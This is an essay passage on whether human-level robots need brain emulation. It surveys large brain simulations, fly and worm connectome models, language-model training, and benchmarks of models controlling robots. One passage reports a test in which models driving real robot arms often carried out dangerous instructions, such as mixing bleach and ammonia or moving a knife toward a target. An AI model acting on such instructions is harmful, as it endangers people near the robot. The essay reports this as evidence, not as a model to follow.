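Fugaku uses about 30 megawatts, so even the lower figure would take roughly as much electricity as the whole world generates.

The calculation assumes that the number of synapses determines the computing power needed. In such a detailed model, much of the computation goes into simulating the compartments, so the number of neurons may be a better guide. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 9,600 times as many as the model, which gives about 300,000 Fugakus, within the same range.

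The estimate also assumes that a hundred thousand supercomputers could work together as smoothly as one. They could not, because neurons simulated on one machine would constantly send spikes to neurons on another, and the spikes would have to arrive on time, so the real number of machines would be higher. It might also be higher because the model has only about 2,900 synapses per neuron, whereas earlier models of a mouse-sized cortex used 6,300 to 8,000. Better chips and software would reduce the number.

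However, the simulation did far less arithmetic than the number of machines suggests. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mouse team estimated its model's speed at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than 2% of Fugaku's peak. If Fugaku kept up this rate for the 32 seconds, it performed about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations for each second of the cortex's activity, or 2.6 × 10¹⁰ per neuron. This is close to the 10¹⁰ per neuron implied by Beniaguev's artificial copy of a single neuron. At the mouse model's rate per neuron, a whole human brain would require between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP/s.

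Even that is at least a million times Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for doing the brain's tasks. The difference arises mainly because the mouse model calculates hundreds of voltages per neuron, thousands of times a second, just to predict when each neuron will spike.

Much of the arithmetic probably describes the physics of the cell rather than anything the cell computes, because the top of the range, about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, is more than a 20-watt brain could perform if each operation erased even one bit. Some of the extra detail may still matter for thinking.

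Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit in Fugaku's memory. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, Fugaku would need about six hours to simulate each second of the monkey's brain activity.

### Human-sized models with simpler neurons

Researchers can run far larger networks if they simplify the neurons. They usually use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one voltage instead of hundreds. Arriving spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it drifts back to its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets.

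This saves a lot of computing. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, representing each by a patch of one square millimeter. The model has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, nearly as many synapses as the mouse cortex on Fugaku. But it ran only about 15 times slower than real time on 32 V100 processors, which together have less than 1% of Fugaku's peak speed.

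Models with simple neurons have reached the size of a human brain. In 2014, a network with about 2% of the brain's neurons used all of Japan's K computer, which took 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operates Fugaku, describes a 2022 model of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum as the first on a human scale. A Chinese project called Digital Brain reached 86 billion neurons in 2024. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a network with the same number of neurons and twice as many synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

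| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer network, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 82,944 nodes |
| RIKEN's model, 2022 | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Fugaku |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |

Computers can now run networks with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, so premise 2 is false if it means that no computer can do this. But these networks cannot think, and the way Feng and colleagues built theirs shows why.

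Starting from brain scans, the researchers divided the brain into about 20,000 small blocks and gave each one neurons in proportion to its volume of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's neurons. They used a second kind of scan, which shows the direction of nerve fibers, to determine how strongly the blocks connect to each other. The program chose the individual connections at random within those limits, and also drew their strengths and delays at random.

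Like Izhikevich's model, the program saves memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses each time it spikes, using a fixed formula that always gives the same random synapses. This works only because the synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not yet know enough about it to choose realistic numbers for a whole brain. Golosio and colleagues note that Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses either.

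Random synapses may be good enough for studying how a seizure spreads. But a person's skills and memories depend on which synapses exist and how strong each one is, and nobody has put those details into the network. The network is like a telephone system with a realistic number of lines in each city but made-up numbers in everyone's address book.

Feng and colleagues also did little to check whether the network behaves like a brain. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, and saw steady activity in the normal version and more irregular activity in a version meant to represent epilepsy. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of networks like theirs and what brain scanners measure in people. The main part of their run took about 50 minutes, but they do not state how much brain time it simulated, so its speed cannot be compared with the mouse model's.

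The simulation averaged 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the machines it used. Sending spikes between the machines slowed it down, because spikes are tiny messages with many destinations. The average message was 357 bytes long, while the links between the machines work best with several thousand bytes at a time. A typical process, one of 295,000 running in parallel, had to send its messages to 19,000 others. Feng and colleagues got much of their speed by bundling these messages together.

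Computer scientists have known about this problem for years. Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, said that since 2014 his group's software had been able to simulate about 1% of the brain's neurons with all their connections. TOP500's *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers* attributes that limit mostly to memory. Zanichelli and colleagues' report on brain emulation likewise concludes that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammalian brains are memory and the connections between processors, and no longer raw processing power. Premise 2 would be more accurate if it named these two bottlenecks.

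### Plans for JUPITER

Diesmann's group now hopes to run a model the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich. The largest network that Golosio, Diesmann and others ran for their paper had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. Their figures for JUPITER, 10¹⁴ synapses and 20 billion neurons, as many neurons as the human cortex has, are a projection, though Futurism wrote that the team had demonstrated that such a network could run there.

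The projection rests partly on a test in which Golosio and colleagues had a few processors build their own shares of a much larger network, as if thousands of others were building the rest. This measures how much memory each processor needs and how long the setup takes. No spikes travel through the network, because most of it is missing, so the test gives little information about how fast the full model would run.

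JUPITER has already been used for other brain research. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* describes CytoNet, which researchers trained there in under five days on images of 21 postmortem human brains. CytoNet helps scientists analyze how cells are arranged in different parts of the brain. It is an image model and does not simulate spiking neurons.

### The Human Brain Project

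The current plans are modest compared with those of the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2009, he said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programs in 2013, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In 2014, hundreds of them signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow aims and management and threatening a boycott. After an outside review, the project replaced its leadership and concentrated more on databases, software and computing services for other researchers. Markram's group published a detailed model of a piece of rat cortex in 2015, but it had about 31,000 neurons, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. The project ended in 2023 without producing the promised model.

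Futurism wrote that the project "fell largely flat". That is a fair judgment of its original promise, but the project also left useful tools. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, Diesmann credits it with helping to support NEST, the software his group uses to simulate large networks.

Computers became able to hold a network as large as a human brain only a few years later than Markram had predicted for his much more detailed model, but biologists did not learn in the same period what to put into it. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts based on hardware alone.

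### The fruit fly's connectome

Fruit flies offer a better test of premise 3, because scientists have the wiring diagram of a fly's brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium, led from Princeton University, published the connectome of one adult female's brain, a map of all its neurons (about 139,000) and the synapses between them (about 50 million).

To make such a map, researchers harden the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

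Philip Shiu and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of the map to build a working model of the whole brain, which they published in *Nature* alongside the connectome. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and a very simple rule for how strongly one neuron affects another:

effect of a spike = number of synapses between the two neurons × +1 or −1 × a constant

The number of synapses comes from the map. The sign is +1 if the chemical the neuron releases makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and −1 if the chemical makes it less likely. Other software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. The constant is the same throughout the brain.

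Shiu's team chose the constant to reproduce a feeding response. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The team adjusted the constant so that stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for this movement fire at a reasonable rate. That motor neuron's response to sugar in the model is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

The model's other predictions are evidence. It identified taste-responsive neurons between the tongue and the muscle that real flies need in order to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger the movement if activated directly. Shiu's team tested this in live flies, using light to switch on chosen types of neuron, and the predictions largely held. The model also correctly predicted how some tastes combine, such as bitterness suppressing the response to sugar. When the team stimulated the model's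 touch-sensitive antennal neurons, activity spread to a small group of neurons that biologists already knew controlled antenna cleaning.

This is impressive for a model with one adjustable constant. It suggests that some behaviors depend mostly on the brain's wiring, and that a model of them can leave out much of what goes on inside each cell. If the same is true of larger brains, that supports the lower estimates of the computing power needed to match them.

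But feeding and grooming suit a model like this because they involve fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle. The model assumes that all neurons have the same electrical properties and that none of them spikes until the experimenter stimulates something, whereas real fly brains are always active. It also leaves out neuromodulators, so it cannot reproduce the effect of hunger on feeding. A hungry fly extends its proboscis for weaker sugar than a well-fed one does, partly because dopamine makes its taste neurons more sensitive. The model's synapses are also fixed, so it cannot learn to avoid a smell.

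Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system. They built an artificial neural network with the same connections as the cells that detect motion, but left the cells' electrical properties and synapse strengths open. They then trained the network to detect movement in videos. After training, many of its artificial cells responded much as the corresponding cells do in living flies. Training could fill in values missing from the map because the team already knew what this part of the brain does. Researchers often don't know this about other parts.

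### Giving the fly a body

A brain model can show realistic behavior only if it controls a body. Researchers have built detailed virtual flies whose jointed legs move according to the laws of physics, and Shiu's brain model can be connected to one. But someone then has to decide how the model's signals move the legs.

In a real fly, most of the neurons that move the legs are in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. The brain sends it commands such as "walk" or "turn left", and the nerve cord produces the steps. The 2024 map does not include the nerve cord, but modelers can replace it with a walking program that they have trained or written separately. The virtual fly may then walk well, but its steps are evidence about the walking program. Only the timing of its walks and the direction of its turns could be evidence about the brain model, and even those depend on how the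 modelers translated the brain's signals into commands.

Videos of virtual animals can therefore be misleading. A better test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living fly and see whether behavior changes in the same way in both. Zanichelli and colleagues want such tests to become standard, and note that modelers do not yet routinely connect brain models to bodies.

### The worm *C. elegans*

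The most common form of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the hermaphrodite, has only 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the worm. A lack of computing power cannot be the reason, since an ordinary laptop can easily simulate 302 neurons, even in fair detail.

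This is partly because a wiring diagram does not show how strong a connection is, and often does not show whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Many of the worm's neurons also signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a modeler needs to know exactly how each cell responds.

In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others reacted, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted. One reason is that some neurons release chemicals that drift through the body and affect cells those neurons have no synapse with, so even a perfect map of the synapses would not show these signals.

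Researchers have judged fly and worm models by different standards, which is why a model of 127,000 fly neurons can be said to work when nobody can copy a worm's 302. Shiu's fly model reproduces a few behaviors, which is less than an emulation would have to do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models, including some with virtual bodies, can also reproduce a few behaviors. Nobody has a model of either animal that behaves correctly in situations its makers did not choose.

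The worm is strong evidence that copying a brain is hard even when it takes little computing power, but it is weaker evidence about robots, because engineers can build a machine that crawls without copying a worm.

### What data are missing

Shiu and Arkhipov co-wrote the report on brain emulation, so its list of problems comes partly from people who build these models. They consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit than hardware.

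One of the biggest gaps is in recordings of neurons' activity. Scientists can now record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, and from nearly all the neurons in a zebrafish larva, by making cells glow when calcium flows into them. But calcium changes too slowly to show each spike. A newer method that makes cells glow according to their voltage shows single spikes, but only in tens of thousands of neurons at once. No one has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

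Even complete recordings might not settle how a brain works. Suppose that neuron B always spikes just after neuron A. A might cause B to spike, or a third neuron might drive both, with a slightly longer route to B. Models of the two explanations would match the recording equally well but predict different results if A died. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to activate or silence A, as Randi's team did with the worm. Doing this for every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person, is not practical with any current method.

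Synapse maps and recordings of brain activity also rarely come from the same animal. Mapping the synapses destroys the brain, so researchers have to record first and then find the same cells again in the slices. Without both from one animal, a modeler has to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity, although the two animals' synapses differ.

Electron microscopes miss most of the brain's molecules. They show a synapse's shape but little about which receptors it has or which ion channels the neuron uses, and these help determine how strongly the cell responds. Expansion microscopy is a promising alternative. It makes the tissue swell until researchers can see the synapses with an ordinary light microscope, and it also lets them label particular proteins.

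The cost of mapping has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The true figures at today's prices would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, which leaves more mistakes for people to correct. For a human map, the cost would have to fall by another factor of a thousand or more.

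Researchers also haven't agreed on how to test a brain emulation. The easiest test is to predict neurons' activity from their activity a moment earlier. But activity often changes slowly, so a model can score fairly well by predicting no change. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a model should also produce the right behavior in a body and respond correctly when someone interferes with its neurons. Without such tests, it is hard to know which biological details modelers can leave out, and therefore which data are worth collecting.

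They recommend collecting all of these data for worms, zebrafish larvae and flies first, then leaving out one detail at a time to see which ones the models need. If most details don't matter, larger brains could be much easier to copy.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. More money could greatly speed up progress in such a small field, so its past pace is a poor guide to how long emulating a human brain will take. Still, nothing in their report suggests that anyone will do it within ten years. If a human-level humanoid robot needed an emulated brain, premise 3 would be enough to rule it out for the near term.

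### Would complete data be enough?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscientists would understand the brain even if they could measure everything in it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand it completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answers.

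They used a software model of the chip that included all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches it calculates with. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviors".

One of their experiments imitated studies of brain damage. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. Each transistor does a small, general job, such as helping to add two numbers, and only *Donkey Kong* happened to depend on these ones to start. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

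They also looked for transistors whose activity matched the brightness of the picture, much as researchers look for neurons that respond to certain images. They found some, but these did not explain how the chip produces a picture. Other methods, including ones that search large recordings for common patterns, detected real features such as the clock signal that keeps the chip in step. None of them revealed that the chip is organized into circuits for arithmetic, memory and control that run a program one instruction at a time.

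The comparison may be unfair, because the methods might work better on a brain than on a chip. A brain has many kinds of neurons in areas with different jobs, and it usually keeps working after losing a single cell, whereas one broken transistor can stop the whole chip. Brain researchers also choose the behaviors they study more carefully than Jonas and Kording chose their three games. But no one knows a brain well enough to check whether the methods work better on it, which is why Jonas and Kording used a chip.

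Their study supports premise 3 in one respect, since it suggests that large amounts of new data may not bring understanding by themselves. But it also shows that copying does not always require that kind of understanding. The software model of the chip ran all three games, and its makers could have built it without knowing what an instruction was, because they had traced the wiring from photographs and knew how a single transistor works. Similarly, someone with a complete wiring diagram and accurate rules for each type of cell and synapse could in principle emulate a brain without any theory of thought. For the fly, researchers have most of the diagram but only rough versions of the rules.

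## What language models can do without a model of the brain

Language models now write software, help solve open problems in mathematics and win games they have never seen, though nobody built them by copying a brain. They are therefore the main test of premise 3, the claim that human-level thinking requires an understanding of the brain that we lack.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula whose parameters start at random values. During training, a computer feeds it text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The computer then calculates the error, or loss:

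loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that really came next)

Suppose the text is "You can pull a sled with a string, but you can't push it", and the model is predicting the word after "can't". The loss is 0.69 if it gave "push" a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave "push" only 1%. The computer uses a calculation called backpropagation to work out how a tiny change in each parameter would have affected the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. No one tells the model that strings go slack, but a model whose parameters reflect this fact will predict such sentences better.

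Companies then train the model to be useful. People write or rate sample answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. Many models also write out a long series of steps before they answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this technique as the innovation that first let language models solve some puzzles unlike any in their training data.

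### What the design owes to neuroscience

Several early ideas in AI came from the study of brains and animals. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. The units in today's networks still add up weighted inputs. The layered structure of image-recognition networks came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of psychologists' experiments on how animals learn from rewards. Neuroscientists later found that the firing of dopamine neurons closely resembles an error signal computer scientists were already using, so in that case engineering helped explain the brain.

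The later design is mostly engineering. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. They wanted better machine translation, and a great advantage of their design was that chips could process all the words of a training text at once. The Transformer's central operation is called "attention", a term from psychology, but it is a weighted average. For each token, the model calculates how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in their information in those proportions. Backpropagation is even less like the brain. It sends exact error signals backward through the same connections that carried the signals forward, and neuroscientists have not found anything in the brain that clearly does this.

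AI did need some neuroscience, as a defender of premise 3 could point out, but the borrowed ideas were simple and are now decades old. None of them required the circuit diagram or the equations that Freedman said were missing.

Language models depend on human brains in another way, because they learn from text that people wrote. They are like the diary model, but trained on millions of people's writing. They are therefore probably weakest at things people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

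### Games without instructions

Exam scores are weak evidence of thinking, because a model may have seen similar questions in training. The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that are new to the test-taker. But the older versions seem to have leaked into training data. When the foundation that runs the tests tried them on Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the tests' own number code for colors (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although nobody had mentioned the code or the name of the test.

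ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo action and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player can rely only on basic ideas, such as the ideas that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything lowers the score.

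When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI score was 0.50%. The foundation argued that a language model's reasoning, unlike a person's, was tied to its knowledge of a subject.

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard one is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites only the higher score. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one is at least as relevant to judging what a machine can do, because a robot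 could use the same memory features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that these features made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Its human baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

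This is strong evidence against the idea that only a brain-like machine can work out an unfamiliar situation. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and nothing in them changes until the player moves. ARC Prize points out that the games lack the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

Longer work is harder to measure. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long the tasks can be for a model to succeed 50% of the time. The estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure cannot show how much newer models have improved beyond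 that. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for most robot jobs.

### Common sense

In 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began trying to write down the common sense that Big Think found missing in robots. Its staff entered everyday facts by hand and were still doing so decades later. Language models have made that work largely unnecessary. They can explain why you can pull something with a string but not push it, because people have written enough about strings, sleds and shoelaces for the models to learn the pattern.

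It is less clear whether a model uses such facts when nobody brings them up. Robot tests are useful here because the relevant fact is in the scene, not in the question. RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated robot tasks, includes arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that Astra did extremely well on tasks like this, which need "book smarts" but only simple movements. In a test by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 put a block in a bowl that was covered with a piece of paper, though it took seven minutes.

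The results are much worse when models need to refuse dangerous instructions. Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which Robocurve connected three models to real robot arms. In one scene, the robot had a knife, a loaf of bread and a doll, and the instruction identified its target only as something that was not bread. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 times, while Astra carried out the movement 17 times out of 20. The other four instructions were to put a metal screwdriver in a toaster, a can of compressed air on a burning hotplate and a power bank in water, and to mix liquids labeled as bleach and ammonia. Fable refused none of its 80 attempts at these. Across all five instructions, Astra refused for safety reasons in only two of its 100 attempts.

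These questions would be easy in writing. The models probably had the facts but did not apply them while producing movements, and Robocurve's head, Jay Chooi, noted that a physical scene is very different from the conditions language models were optimized for. Refusal is an imperfect measure of common sense, though, because a model might recognize the danger and follow the instruction anyway. Robocurve also used only five scenes, with one wording each.

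Other mistakes come from misjudging where things are. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) describes two from tests in which Anthropic let language models steer a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a trash can but judged it to be safely off to one side, and the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of meters. Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table itself, and made the robot charge at the door. Both models are older than Astra, but a longer list of facts would not have prevented either mistake.

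### Learning after training

The other gap Big Think described was rewiring. Engineers have good reason to keep a language model's parameters fixed after training, because the same parameters support many skills and training on new material tends to damage old skills. Psychologists studying small networks described this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples with new ones, protecting the parameters that matter most for old skills, or adding a few new parameters and leaving the rest alone. Researchers have not yet made a general model that keeps learning from experience for years, as people do. Companies mostly train a new version to replace the old one.

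Models can still adapt through in-context learning, using information in their current input without changing any parameters. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to Astra, which then did the task with a robot arm on the first try. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often Astra would succeed.

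Berman and colleagues tested the limits more carefully. They gave models a map of an L-shaped hallway and asked for every movement command in advance, with no camera to correct mistakes. The models did badly at first but improved with practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after seeing just one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even with 20 practice runs. In another experiment, the researchers deleted most of a model's record of what it had done with a robot arm. Only one model got significantly worse, which suggests that the others had relied mostly on their most recent steps.

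A model can keep information for longer by writing notes. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept a shorthand record of where objects were, what each control did and what it planned to do next. A household robot could likewise note that the bathroom door sticks and read this a year later. Notes seem less suitable for physical skills, since few people could learn to ride a bicycle from notes they had written themselves.

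However, keeping a model's parameters fixed is a design choice. One breakthrough in the 2024 ARC Prize competition was test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in a task before it answers. This method scored 53.5% on the first ARC-AGI test.

A robot also needs less rewiring than a stroke patient, because its owner can replace a broken arm and its maker can reload the model. But the robot still has to get better at working in the particular home or workplace where it is used, and present methods achieve this only partly. Knowing how the brain avoids forgetting might help engineers with this, and research on synapses has already inspired one way of protecting old parameters. Among the thinking skills, this is the best case for premise 3, although it makes neuroscience a possible source of ideas rather than a requirement.

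### Giving a language model a robot

Berman and colleagues published their tests in July 2026, before Astra was available. They found that the same model could look capable or hopeless depending on how they connected it to the robot. When models chose each movement of a simulated arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, their success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* compares these rates with 86% for MolmoAct, a much smaller network trained specifically for robot arms. No language model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

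A small aid sometimes helped a lot. Berman's team gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The model's main difficulty had been locating things precisely.

Two months later, Astra did much better. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth version was very good. Robocurve's test of putting a block in a bowl is more informative. The success rate rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. But Huxiu reports that Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. In such setups, Astra specifies where the gripper should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles. Neither is very good at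 using touch to guide a piece into a tight hole.

Astra was also slow. When someone had it control a walking robot dog directly, at 50 commands a second, the dog lasted five seconds. Berman's team avoided this problem by pausing the simulation while a model generated its next command. Without pauses, their legged robots would have needed about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. This somewhat supports premise 2, because faster computing would help, but the language model can leave balance to a small, fast program.

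Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested this arrangement in November 2026. Nine language models wrote programs to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it upright. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first with 71 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the September version. It completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms instead of using its fingers.

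The ranking differed from rankings of general ability, so being good at thinking doesn't necessarily make a model equally good at using a body. Claude Fable 5.2, which led Artificial Analysis's general index that month according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, was 13.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra at controlling the humanoid.

Some of the remaining difficulty is in the software between the model and the robot. When Robocurve let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, it stood three bottles upright in 10 of 10 attempts, up from 5, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found something similar with a two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms using camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30%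 for conventional software. When it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells AI training data and testing, so independent confirmation would be useful.

In a study described in The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, none of twelve leading models could write robot control programs as reliable as human-written ones in a single attempt, although extra computing and repeated attempts narrowed the gap.

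### Yann LeCun on the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. He compares the data that a model and a child receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second:

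16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model.

The reply is that models now learn from images as well as text, and that their grasp of physical situations has improved faster than this argument would suggest. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026), who works on AI at MIT, lists the usual objections to letting language models control robots (slowness, poor spatial intelligence and weak physical understanding) and says that newer models are starting to overcome them. He also says that such robots still perform far worse than ones with dedicated software. Their failures at gripping and fitting things together are the ones we would expect if LeCun is right. His argument matters a great deal here because it is about what robots can do, but it does not support premise 3. His alternative, training networks on video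 until they can predict what will happen next, requires no more neuroscience than a language model does.

LeCun has a second argument, about errors. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1%. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Models that check their work do often recover; otherwise they could hardly finish tasks that take a person hours. In the physical world, some mistakes can't be undone. Artificial Analysis told the nine models it tested that a dish was fragile, and seven of them still broke it at least once.

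### Gary Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and fail unpredictably on others, so an impressive demonstration is a poor guide to the next attempt. This may be the most practical objection for robots. Hindustan Times makes a similar point, that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. A robot that does 500 small jobs a day will fail on average 25 times a day if it succeeds 95% of the time, and once every two days if it succeeds 99.9% of the time.

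Success rates have risen, but the published tests are too small to establish that kind of reliability. Robocurve's 10 out of 10 with the bottles is encouraging, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 18 ten-attempt tests.

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Astra's behavior in ARC-AGI-3 partly supports him. It recorded the games as logical rules, and when ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote its own programs to find paths through mazes and predict where guards would move. But no one programmed the rules into Astra, and neither its approach nor Marcus's requires a theory of the brain.

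### Does it matter whether the machine understands?

Other critics say that a machine can give all the right answers and still understand nothing. The philosopher John Searle argued this in 1980 by imagining a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. People outside the room would think the person understood them.

If Searle was right, Astra can paint the Golden Gate Bridge without understanding what a bridge is. That would matter for whether Astra has a mind, but it wouldn't change the painting. A robot's owner has reason to care about missing understanding only if it leads to mistakes, and people can look for those directly, as Robocurve did with the toaster. Searle also held that a program simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese either. So even someone who accepts his argument has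 no reason to think programmers could fix the problem by learning more about how neurons work.

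## Machines that read faces and emotions

Reading faces seems the hardest ability to achieve without copying a brain, but it combines tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a household robot opens the door to a visitor. It may recognize her as Maria, its owner's sister, notice that she is smiling, and infer that she is happy. That inference could be wrong, because people also smile to be polite. Computers are now very good at recognizing faces, and fairly good at detecting smiles if the light is good and the person is facing the camera. Psychologists still disagree about how much anyone can learn from a person's face about what they feel.
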